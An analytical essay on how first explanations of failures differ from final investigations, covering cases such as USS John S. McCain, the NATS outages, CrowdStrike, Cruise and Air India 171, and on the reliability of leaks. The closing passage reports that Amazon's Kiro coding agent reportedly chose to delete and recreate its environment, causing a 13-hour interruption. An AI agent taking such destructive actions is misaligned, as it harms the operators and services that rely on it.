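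Doubts about Autopilot's role arose within weeks. Autopilot, Tesla's partly automated driving system, needs both its cruise control and its steering function, Autosteer. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2021 described a test of a similar car on the same road. The cruise control worked but Autosteer was unavailable, which CBS News attributes to a lack of lane lines. In October the NTSB announced that both front seats had been occupied. An impact had bent the steering wheel, and the car had reached 67 mph in the last five seconds.

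The final report of February 2023 found that the driver was probably at the wheel during the crash and moved to the back afterwards, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Driver in Suspicious Texas Tesla Crash Apparently Moved to Rear Seat* (2023). The car's recorder showed a fastened belt in the driver's seat and accelerator movements consistent with a human foot. The driver's blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as speeding and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

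The evidence against the first account is strong, because the bent wheel and the car's data both contradict it. The constable was right that the driver's seat was empty when rescuers arrived, but wrong to assume it had been empty during the crash. The car did contribute to the deaths, since the collision damaged its battery and started the fire, but the headlines had been about a different danger.

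A more recent crash in the same county is harder to blame on either the driver or the car. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy and killed a person inside. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged the car's "Full Self Driving (Supervised)" system, then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. A headline could truthfully report either fact. The NTSB had not yet determined a cause when it released these facts in July, and they do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

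### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. People first blamed the ship, then the crew, and finally the way the Navy had equipped and trained them.

The Maritime Executive's *USS John S. McCain May Have Suffered Steering Failure* (2017) relays the first account, which an unnamed Navy official gave to CNN. SC Magazine reported that this account set off speculation about a cyberattack. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, said there were "no indications right now" of one but that the review would consider every possibility. Within about a week, Navy officials said an inquiry had found no sign of an attack, according to a USNI News story that the RNT Foundation (2017) republished.

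Ten weeks after the collision, the Navy mainly blamed its sailors. The Navy's summary, reproduced in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), lists complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedures as the primary causes, and poor knowledge of the ship's controls as a major contributing factor.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concludes that the ship never lost its steering, which was available throughout from a different station on the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica in 2019, describe how the crew lost track of which station had control. The destroyer's touch-screen navigation system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting the system and ran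 it in a backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take control of the steering alone. In the normal mode, two sailors had to press buttons before control could pass between their stations.

Shortly before the collision, Sanchez ordered a second sailor to take over the speed controls so that the helmsman could concentrate on steering. During this handover, someone transferred the steering too. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he called out a loss of steering. The screens showed which station had control only in a small box of green text. The handover had also separated the controls for the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one shaft, and the ship swung to the left.

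The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. It also found that the design of the touch screen made the crew's errors more likely, and that the crew could have regained control, and would probably have avoided the collision, by pressing an emergency button on the bridge. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reprints all 27 of the NTSB's conclusions. Miller and colleagues found that many sailors misunderstood what the button did. Singapore's investigation found that several of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with "significantly different" controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

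The official who spoke to CNN had repeated the helmsman's belief, which was itself a symptom of the failure. The Navy's later account named real errors by the crew but put less weight on the design that made them more likely. How the steering was transferred is less certain than the reports suggest. Nobody has established who did it, and three sailors who were at the controls denied touching anything that could have done it. Investigators ruled out a malfunction using the navigation system's own logs. These are probably more reliable than the memories of sailors under investigation, but they might not show a fault that the system failed to detect.

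### Self-interest and the habit of blaming people

People who give the first explanation of a failure may be protecting themselves, or they may share the common habit of blaming individuals and overlooking their circumstances. Neither reason accounts for all of these cases.

| First explanation | Who gave it | Did it suit them? | Did it blame a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25: no overdose, or a bad switch | The maker | Mostly, though the switch was its own part | No |
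| Horizon: theft or carelessness | The owner of the software | Yes | Yes |
| Spring: nobody at the wheel | A county constable | No obvious benefit | Only for leaving the seat |
| McCain, within days: steering failure | An unnamed Navy official | Impossible to tell | No |
| McCain, ten weeks later: a complacent crew | The Navy | Yes | Yes |

AECL's denial may have been sincere even though it suited the company. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. An engineer who trusted that figure would naturally have checked the hospital's wiring first. Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for what AECL said about other accidents. The physicist in Tyler said that AECL staff told him they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated the one in Hamilton. Self-interest is the more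 likely reason, but Leveson and Turner also describe a company with no proper system for following up accident reports, so some of its staff may not have known about it.

The evidence on whether the Navy tried to hide the system's flaws is mixed. Miller and colleagues found that it prosecuted Sanchez and a chief petty officer while its own investigators were learning how much the control system had contributed. The petty officer was responsible for training sailors on the system but had received at most an hour of instruction. The Navy later told all its destroyers to split steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done that night. But it also removed five more senior commanders, four of them admirals, and published a review that mentioned "known vulnerabilities" in the system, which it is unlikely to have done if it was determined to hide them. A Navy spokesman maintained that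 the collision had no single cause and that the navigation system had not played a major role.

The evidence for a habit of blaming people comes partly from psychology, where researchers call it the *fundamental attribution error*. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew the writers had been told which side to take, they tended to think the essays showed the writers' real opinions.

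O'Reilly's *The New View of Human Error* recounts a parallel from accident research. In 1947, the psychologist Paul Fitts went through 460 cases of "pilot error" and found that in many of them pilots had confused the flap and landing gear handles. Blaming the pilots had hidden a problem with the cockpit. Fitts studied only cases already labelled pilot error, so his findings cannot show how often investigators apply that label wrongly. Dekker (2002), a researcher on human error, argues from experience rather than measurement that even investigators who reject blaming individuals easily slip back into hunting for "bad apples".

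The habit of blaming the person rather than the machine fits the Post Office Horizon case and the Navy's verdict on the crew of the USS John S. McCain. It doesn't fit the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, where much of the attention went to the car even though a drunk driver was the more ordinary explanation. Nor does it fit the first days after the McCain collision, when people suspected the equipment and then hackers.

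Misleading symptoms are a simpler explanation that fits all four cases, and they also led Cloudflare's engineers to suspect an attack. The Therac-25 displayed no dose or a small one, Horizon displayed missing money, the driver's seat was empty, and turning the ship's wheel had no effect. This explanation is also the easiest to apply in hindsight, because almost any wrong account rests on some clue. It is still useful in practice because three of the four clues came from the machine under suspicion.

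A machine's records are most useful when something outside the machine confirms them. In Spring, Texas, investigators could compare the car's data with a bent steering wheel. The sub-postmasters usually had no separate record that could contradict Horizon. The Therac-25 kept too little information for anyone to reconstruct what it had done. When hospitals asked AECL in 1987 for a printed log to help diagnose faults, the company replied that the machine did not have enough memory.

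## First explanations that were true but incomplete

The constable in Spring and AECL's engineers were wrong about what had happened. Many other first explanations are right about the trigger but leave out the contributing causes that let it do so much harm. Such an account is true, so nobody has to retract it, but it can still lead people to the wrong repair. If a company deletes a faulty file but still sends every file to all its customers at once, the next faulty file may do as much damage.

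Every early explanation leaves something out. A gap is serious when filling it would change what people repair or whom they hold responsible.

### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, could not process flight plans automatically for almost six hours. Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations, according to *Regulator publishes progress report on independent review* by the UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

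The software that failed receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European agency that collects them, and extracts the UK part of each route for controllers. A route is a list of *waypoints*, named points on the map, and more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another. The preliminary report by NATS (2023) and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explain how one such pair stopped the system:

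1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. One of its waypoints was DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
2. Eurocontrol converted the plan to a European format, which kept the original route and added a longer list of waypoints. The longer list included Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
3. NATS's software searched the longer list for the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.
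4. It then looked for both points in the original route. It found the entry point but not the exit point, which Eurocontrol had added. The designers had allowed for this, so the software tried the next waypoint along, which was missing too, and then the one after that, DVL.
5. The original route did contain a DVL, but it was the one in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.
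6. The software could not extract a UK section from this, so it disconnected itself to keep wrong data from reaching controllers.

The backup system took over, received the same plan and shut down in the same way because it ran the same software. Both systems had stopped within 20 seconds. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, which would have protected NATS against a broken server or a cut cable.

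NATS had four hours of stored flight data, and staff could enter new plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handled at busy times. NATS restricted the number of flights from 11:00.

### What NATS reported after nine days

NATS published its preliminary report on 6 September. It accurately described the confusion between the two waypoints and called it the "root cause". In the first days, some British newspapers had reported that a French airline had filed a faulty flight plan, but NATS made clear that the plan had met international standards.

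Euronews reported that NATS called the failure a "one in 15 million" event. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans since October 2018, and the main and backup systems had never both failed before. The figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that handles 15 million plans in five years should encounter such an event about once in that time.

NATS listed nine matters still to investigate, including how the manufacturer had coded and tested the software and whether staff could have restored it faster. In the statement issued with the report, NATS (2023) went further and promised a solution "to avoid any possible recurrence". That promise was reasonable for flight plans with the same pattern of duplicate names, which NATS had begun to filter out, but it gave no reason to expect that the next unreadable plan would do less harm.

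### What the independent review added

The CAA appointed an independent panel, chaired by Jeff Halliwell, and published the panel's final report on 14 November 2024, more than 14 months after the failure. The panel confirmed NATS's account of the trigger and added much about why the fault was in the software and why the recovery took so long.

NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names, and its design document required the software to cope with them. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that its programmers had missed this logic because the code was more complex than they had expected. With it, the software would have ignored the DVL in North Dakota. Both companies maintained that no testing before the launch could reasonably have revealed the combination of circumstances on that flight from Los Angeles. They may be right about the exact combination, but testers only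 needed to check a written requirement, and the panel said it would have expected both companies to do so. The failure therefore looks less like bad luck than the figure of one in 15 million suggests.

The engineers on site restarted the software several times without success. The message system that fed it removed a plan from its queue only after the software had processed it. The Los Angeles plan therefore stayed at the front and stopped the software again whenever the engineers reconnected the two systems. The solution was to move that plan into a separate queue, but NATS's engineers did not know this until the manufacturer told them.

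The panel found several reasons for the delay:

- **Staffing.** NATS's expert on the system was at home, on call. NATS planned its experts' shifts around maintenance work, and it scheduled none on public holidays, however busy the airspace was.
- **Remote access.** The expert could not do a full restart from home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. The system also had trouble verifying the expert's password.
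- **Escalation.** Staff followed the official procedure, under which they did not ask for help from NATS's design expert for more than three hours or from the manufacturer for more than four. No single manager was in charge of the incident.

In its preliminary report, NATS wrote that its experts worked by video link so that they could start "without time lost to travel by support engineers". That was true of the diagnosis, but travel did delay the restart.

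Frequentis Comsoft, the system's manufacturer, estimated that it found the solution within half an hour of NATS's call. An earlier call would probably have shortened the disruption, but it is hard to say by how much. NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes before the call, which Frequentis Comsoft said helped, and NATS still had to test the system before using it again.

NATS calculated that keeping such experts on site at all times would take another 102 people and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel estimated that the failure cost roughly £75 million to £100 million in total. Over the five years the software had been running, the extra staff would have cost nearly as much as the failure, and they could only have shortened it. The panel accepted that permanent cover might not be worth the money, but saw a case for having it during the busy summer months.

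The review also looked at how the failure affected passengers, while NATS had said compensation was outside its remit. The panel found that the disruption often lasted several days and had considerable financial and emotional consequences. It wanted to survey passengers, but the airlines held their contact details and declined to help, and one suggested such research was a distraction. The panel commissioned interviews instead, which could not show how common each problem was. As transport secretary, Haigh (2024) told Parliament in *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure* that the whole aviation sector needed to work together better in such events.

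Some of this would have come out without an outside panel, because NATS also wrote its own 84-page final report, with sections on escalation, command and communications.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

On 23 September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as it arrived at Mars. A week later NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, said the likely reason was that one team had used English units and the other had used metric.

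The first explanation for the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, a mix-up of units, was correct. Software from Lockheed Martin, which had built the spacecraft, gave the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The errors built up over the nine-month flight. The navigators had aimed to pass about 226 kilometres above the surface, but the spacecraft came in at about 57 kilometres, well below the roughly 80 kilometres at which it could have survived.

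In its first report, in November 1999, NASA's Mishap Investigation Board agreed that the units error was the root cause and added eight contributing causes. The navigators had not noticed that their model of the thruster firings was wrong, they knew too little about the spacecraft, and there were too few of them. The project did not carry out a possible final course correction, and it managed the handover from development to operations badly. Its teams communicated poorly, its staff received too little training, and it did not properly check the ground software.

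The unit error had been producing odd results for months. The navigators could not use the faulty files at first because they were in the wrong format. When they began using them in April, they noticed a discrepancy within about a week. They reported it by email instead of through the formal problem-reporting system, and nobody resolved it. A better process could have caught the error well before the spacecraft reached Mars.

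On the day the laboratory announced the mix-up, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's checks to detect it. The story most people remember omits that failure, so the official first explanation was more complete than the popular one. The same was true in the Hawaii case, where the FCC's chairman identified the missing safeguards while most coverage was about a wrong button.

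The missing half of the explanation mattered almost immediately, because NASA had a second spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, due to land on 3 December. NASA lost that one too, probably because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early. More thorough testing might have prevented this, but checking the units could not have.

### CrowdStrike

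On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from CrowdStrike, a security company, triggered crashes on about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Many early headlines called it a "Microsoft outage". People saw Windows error screens, and Microsoft's cloud service had had an unrelated outage in the central United States hours before. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, attributed the crashes to the update the same day.

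Still, the label was partly accurate, because CrowdStrike's software ran in the *kernel*, the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. The software also loaded early during start-up, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and somebody had to repair them by hand. The disruption therefore lasted for days, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

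Programmers soon published their own analyses of the crash. In a thread that spread widely, Zach Vorhies, a former Google employee, blamed a *null pointer*, an address that leads nowhere. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, showed that the crash data did not support this. Others noticed that some copies of the update file were full of zeros, but CrowdStrike said the next day that the zeros had not caused the crash. Patrick Wardle, another security researcher, came closer when he wrote on the first day that the software had taken an invalid address from position 20 in a list. Programmers count from zero, so that was the 21st entry.

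In its preliminary review of 24 July, CrowdStrike said a bug in its checking software had let faulty content through. The company had relied on that check and on earlier successful updates, and it promised to release future updates in stages. Its root cause analysis of 6 August explained why the 21st entry was invalid. The update defined 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the 21st. The mismatch had existed for months, but earlier updates and tests had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software had never needed to read it. The checking software was also written on the wrong assumption that all 21 would be supplied.

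Wardle could see where the program had crashed, but without CrowdStrike's source code and test records he could not say why the company had missed the fault. The preliminary review had already shown what best explains the scale of the damage, which is that CrowdStrike released the update to so many computers at once. The root cause analysis mostly added detail about the trigger. Customers could therefore have learned within five days what CrowdStrike most needed to change. CrowdStrike produced both documents itself, although it hired two outside firms to review its code and quality control.

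### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, already knew what its first explanation left out, unlike the people who gave the first explanations in the other cases.

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise said publicly that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", and showed reporters a video that ended when the car stopped. This account was true, but it left out that the car then moved again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

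The omission made it seem that the robotaxi had only limited the harm from an accident a human caused, when it had also added to the pedestrian's injuries by moving again after it stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and so tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to fix this fault, which people who had heard only the first version would not have known to look for.

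Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met California's vehicle regulator on 3 October. Staff said they had played officials the full video and relied on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. That conclusion deserves some caution, since Cruise paid for the investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine.

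A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a company left something out because it did not know or because it did not want to say. In this case, asking what the car did after the video ended would have helped.

### The NATS failure of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, NATS failed again when controllers at its centre for high-altitude traffic over England and Wales lost some of their live flight data. NATS restricted traffic for about six hours. It handled 6,094 flights instead of the roughly 8,000 it had forecast.

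NATS first said, in a series of short updates, that the fault was in its "flight processing system". Its chief executive, Martin Rolfe, ruled out a cyberattack the next day, according to Reynoso (2026) in *UK rules out cyberattack after major flight disruptions*. The Financial Times then reported, citing four people briefed on the incident, that a flight plan for a UK military aircraft had caused the shutdown. Airways' *UK Regulator to Review NATS Outage as Minister Says Resilience Falls Short* (2026) noted that the Guardian had repeated this story without confirming it independently. The Ministry of Defence saw no indication of a military error.

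The preliminary report by NATS (2026), released on 18 September, attributes the failure to a "legacy and previously unknown software defect". Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* describes how it worked. Somebody manually requested a *squawk code*, the number that lets controllers match an aircraft on radar to its flight plan. While the system was processing the request, a more urgent message arrived, and the system paused to deal with it, as it normally would. But the message had arrived during the one millisecond in which the system was partway through updating a value. When the system returned to the request, it produced corrupted data, which spread to other flights' records. This is a timing fault much like the one in the Therac-25.

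NATS says that neither military nor civil operators did anything wrong. That contradicts any suggestion of a military mistake, but the request may still have concerned a military aircraft. The leak could be right about which flight was involved and still misleading about the cause, as the stories about a French airline were in 2023.

A one-millisecond window suggests very bad luck, but the likelihood of the failure also depends on how often urgent messages arrive. If they arrived at random about once a second, roughly one request in a thousand would be affected. NATS says the problem had never occurred before, so the failure must be much less likely than that, or other conditions must have coincided. According to Airways, investigators are still working out the exact timing and whether other factors made the fault more likely.

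A fuller inquiry could also explain why the problem grew. The link between the centre and the flight data system dropped for 45 seconds at 10:02. Engineers logged this and found no hardware fault. Rolfe told officials of a major incident at 13:25. An inquiry could examine whether anyone could have recognised the corrupted data in the hours between, and why one bad record could cut off a whole control centre's live data. NATS describes the dropped connection as a safety feature that isolates serious errors, much as the 2023 software shut itself down to protect controllers. Both designs kept aircraft safe but caused huge disruption, and correcting a line of code does not remove that trade-off.

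The response to the 2023 failure also needs checking. The panel had made 34 recommendations, and CAA (2025) counted 32 of them as dealt with by December 2025. The aviation blog Aero Corner (2026) says the regulator closed the last one on 19 June 2026, less than three months before the new failure. The new defect was in a different system, so it does not prove that the repairs made after 2023 had failed. But some recommendations were about NATS's software testing and engineering cover in general, which should have helped with any system.

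No independent inquiry into the 2026 failure has reported yet. NATS's own full report was due within 60 days, by 7 November. EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026), published four days after that deadline, mentions no such report. The CAA is examining the causes, the effects on passengers, NATS's plans to renew its systems and its response to earlier recommendations. The CAA expects to publish initial findings by the end of January 2027 and a final report by 8 March.

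## How reliable leaks are

A *leak* is information from inside an investigation or company that someone publishes without authorisation, like the story about a military flight plan at NATS. Some parts of a leak can be much more reliable than others. A leak may include *recorded fact*, such as a line from a cockpit recording or an entry in a log. It may also include an investigator's *working hypothesis* about what the facts mean, which the investigator may later drop, or an *interested party's reading*, an interpretation from a company, union or employee with something to gain or lose. News stories often mix these without distinguishing them and attribute everything to "people familiar with the matter".

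Two of the four cases below, Air France 447 and Uber's test car, have final reports. Some of the leaked claims about Air India 171 and Amazon's coding agent are still unresolved.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, read them in mid-May 2011. *Les enjeux de la communication*, a presentation by Del Bono, the BEA's head of communications, describes "very strong" tension after repeated leaks from 16 May in the Wall Street Journal, Le Figaro and Der Spiegel.

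The most influential leak began with a message in which Airbus told its customers that the first reading of the recorders gave no reason for new safety recommendations. Le Figaro reported that the recorders had cleared Airbus and that investigators were now looking at the pilots, according to The Independent's *Pilot error emerges as the most likely cause of Air France crash*. A member of the lower house of the French parliament repeated the claim about Airbus in a question to the government the same day.

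Airbus's message claimed much less than the stories about pilot error. A manufacturer may have no urgent advice to give because no part broke, even if its cockpit confused the pilots. Airbus said the BEA had approved the message, but the BEA declared any information it had not validated "null and void", as AIN's *Airbus, BEA Deny Reaching Conclusions about Air France Flight 447* (2011) reports. The BEA also called the stories "sensationalist", according to AVweb's *Airbus FDR Shows No Mechanical Malfunctions*.

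Both companies had a lot to lose. They faced a criminal investigation and claims from families, and Airbus hoped to announce large orders at the Paris air show a few weeks later. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that Air France officials were upset with Airbus, and that a microphone caught the airline's chief executive telling a colleague he had to give rude answers "because of Airbus". Airbus denied leaking the message. On 19 May the French radio station Europe 1 reported that the pilots were not to blame, so the leaks had contradicted each other within four days.

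Other leaks were about what the recorders contained. Flying, a US aviation magazine, relayed a Der Spiegel report whose sources said that the aircraft had stalled after its speed sensors failed, with the two copilots at the controls, and that the captain had rushed back from his rest. On 27 May the BEA published a factual update, *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011). It confirmed all of this except the captain's rush, which it did not mention, and added that the pilot flying had mainly pulled the nose up.

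The leaks were less accurate about the weather. The Independent asked why the pilots had flown into "the eye of the storm". The BEA's update shows that they turned about 12 degrees to avoid the worst of it, and the final report says the autopilot disconnected at the upper edge of a slightly turbulent cloud layer. An expert quoted by Der Spiegel said the captain could be heard rushing in when the aircraft hit bad weather, according to PRI's *Pilots faulted in 2009 crash of Air France flight* (2011). But he returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when a copilot had already called him several times.

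The final report of July 2012 explained why two qualified pilots had held an aircraft in a stall. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The displays showed conflicting speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but the pilot flying raised it.

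The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The investigators asked regulators to review this design.

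The investigators also found that neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The crew received no message that the computers had detected conflicting speeds. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows the pilot where to steer, kept disappearing and returning, and may have made the wrong inputs look right. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them. The first aircraft to get the new model received it two days before the crash. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* (2012) notes that the report went further than expected in criticising the airline's regulators.

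The leaked hypothesis of pilot error was right about what the pilots did but did not explain why they did it. The claim that the recorders had cleared Airbus was wrong about the aircraft's design, even though the engines and control surfaces had worked. French courts have since disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). An appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, and both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

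Even a leak about the finished report was unreliable. The day before the BEA published it, a "source close to the case" told the news agency AFP that the report concluded that the captain had "failed in his duties", according to AVweb's *Source Reportedly Leaks Air France 447 Conclusions*. Those words do not appear in the report's findings or causes. The BEA found that he went to rest without leaving specific instructions for crossing the storm zone, and that the aircraft was already outside its safe limits when he came back. The source may have been thinking of the separate criminal inquiry.

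### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day Sylvia Moir, the city's police chief, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault. She had watched the car's video and thought any driver, human or computer, would have struggled to avoid someone who came out of the shadows.

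On 7 May The Information, a technology news site, reported a different explanation, citing people briefed on the matter. They said Uber had concluded that the car's sensors detected Herzberg but its software did not react in time. The company had tuned the software to ignore "false positives", objects such as a plastic bag that pose no danger, and had apparently made it ignore too much.

The NTSB's preliminary report, published 17 days later, confirmed that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. It also disclosed that Uber disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to brake. In June, Tempe's police concluded that the crash had been "entirely avoidable". They found that the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and could have stopped more than 40 feet short of Herzberg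 if she had been watching the road.

The NTSB's final report of November 2019 reconstructed what the software did:

1. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds the classification kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as standing still or moving along her lane, when she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.
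3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path. This called for an emergency manoeuvre, which started a one-second delay. Uber had added the delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake or swerve violently.
4. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the car to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.
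5. The operator took hold of the steering wheel an instant before the impact and braked after it.

The leak was right that the sensors had detected Herzberg and that Uber's worry about false alarms had delayed the car's response. But the software had repeatedly misjudged where she was going, rather than dismissing her as a plastic bag, and the delay used up most of the remaining time. An engineer who knew only the leaked version might have made the software more sensitive without changing the way it discarded her earlier positions.

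The NTSB also found causes beyond the software. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. The contributing causes included Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to counter their tendency to trust the automation too much. The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing causes, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

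It is unclear whether the leak served anyone's interest. It embarrassed Uber, so the company had little reason to invent it, but it also blamed a wrongly tuned program, which is easier to repair and forgive than a weak safety culture. The anonymous sources came closer to the final report than Moir, the police chief, who spoke on the record. Moir had relied on a video that made the road look very dark, while the sources knew what Uber's engineers had found in the car's data.

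### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed 32 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026). In early July The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that investigators were focusing on the switches that control the engines' fuel supply.

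The preliminary report came out on 12 July and supported that leak. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) wrote that both switches had changed from RUN to CUTOFF about a second apart, just after take-off. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), the engines lost power and could not recover before the aircraft had lost too much height. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The AAIB did not say which pilot had asked, or who had moved the switches and why.

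A few days later the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with US officials' early assessment, reported that the first officer had asked the question and that the recording indicated the captain had turned off the switches. American officials had access to evidence because the countries that design and build an aircraft take part in the investigation. The AAIB explained this arrangement to India's Supreme Court, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The arrangement helps investigators understand the aircraft, but it also gives more people information they could leak.

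The leak combined a claim about who asked the question with an inference about what the question proves. Anyone who can hear the recording and knows the two voices can check the claim. The inference is much harder to check, because the question shows only what the person asking it believed. A sincere belief can be mistaken, as the helmsman's was on the USS John S. McCain. The pilot's answer on the Air India recording is also evidence, but the leaked assessment gave it less weight than the question.

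The Federation of Indian Pilots ran simulator tests and argued that they pointed to a systems or electrical failure rather than pilot error, according to Chitra in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*. The federation represents pilots, so it has an interest in that explanation, just as aircraft and engine makers have an interest in the cause being pilot error. A simulator can show whether a sequence of events is plausible, but not whether it happened on this flight.

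In July 2026 a court filing revealed that the AAIB had transcribed the cockpit recording and carried out a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) notes that the filing did not say whose state of mind was studied. Investigators have reason to examine the health and state of mind of both pilots, whatever they suspect, so the study was not necessarily of the captain, though readers who remember the leak may assume it was.

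The final report is late. The government told the court in July that it would submit a draft under seal in the first week of October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government said the inquiry was in its final stage and asked for another two to three weeks. The court was hearing a petition from the captain's father for an independent investigation, and a lawyer for the petitioners pointed out that the final report was still not public, according to Mohanty (2026), in *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*. The report was still pending on 21 November, according to James (2026), in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*. Until the AAIB publishes its findings, there is no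 sound basis for blaming either pilot or the aircraft.

### Amazon's coding agent

Kiro is Amazon's coding *agent*, a program that uses an AI model to write software and can make changes by itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption in Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours and happened after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

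Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A *role*, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change, had the wrong settings. The company said this could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it.

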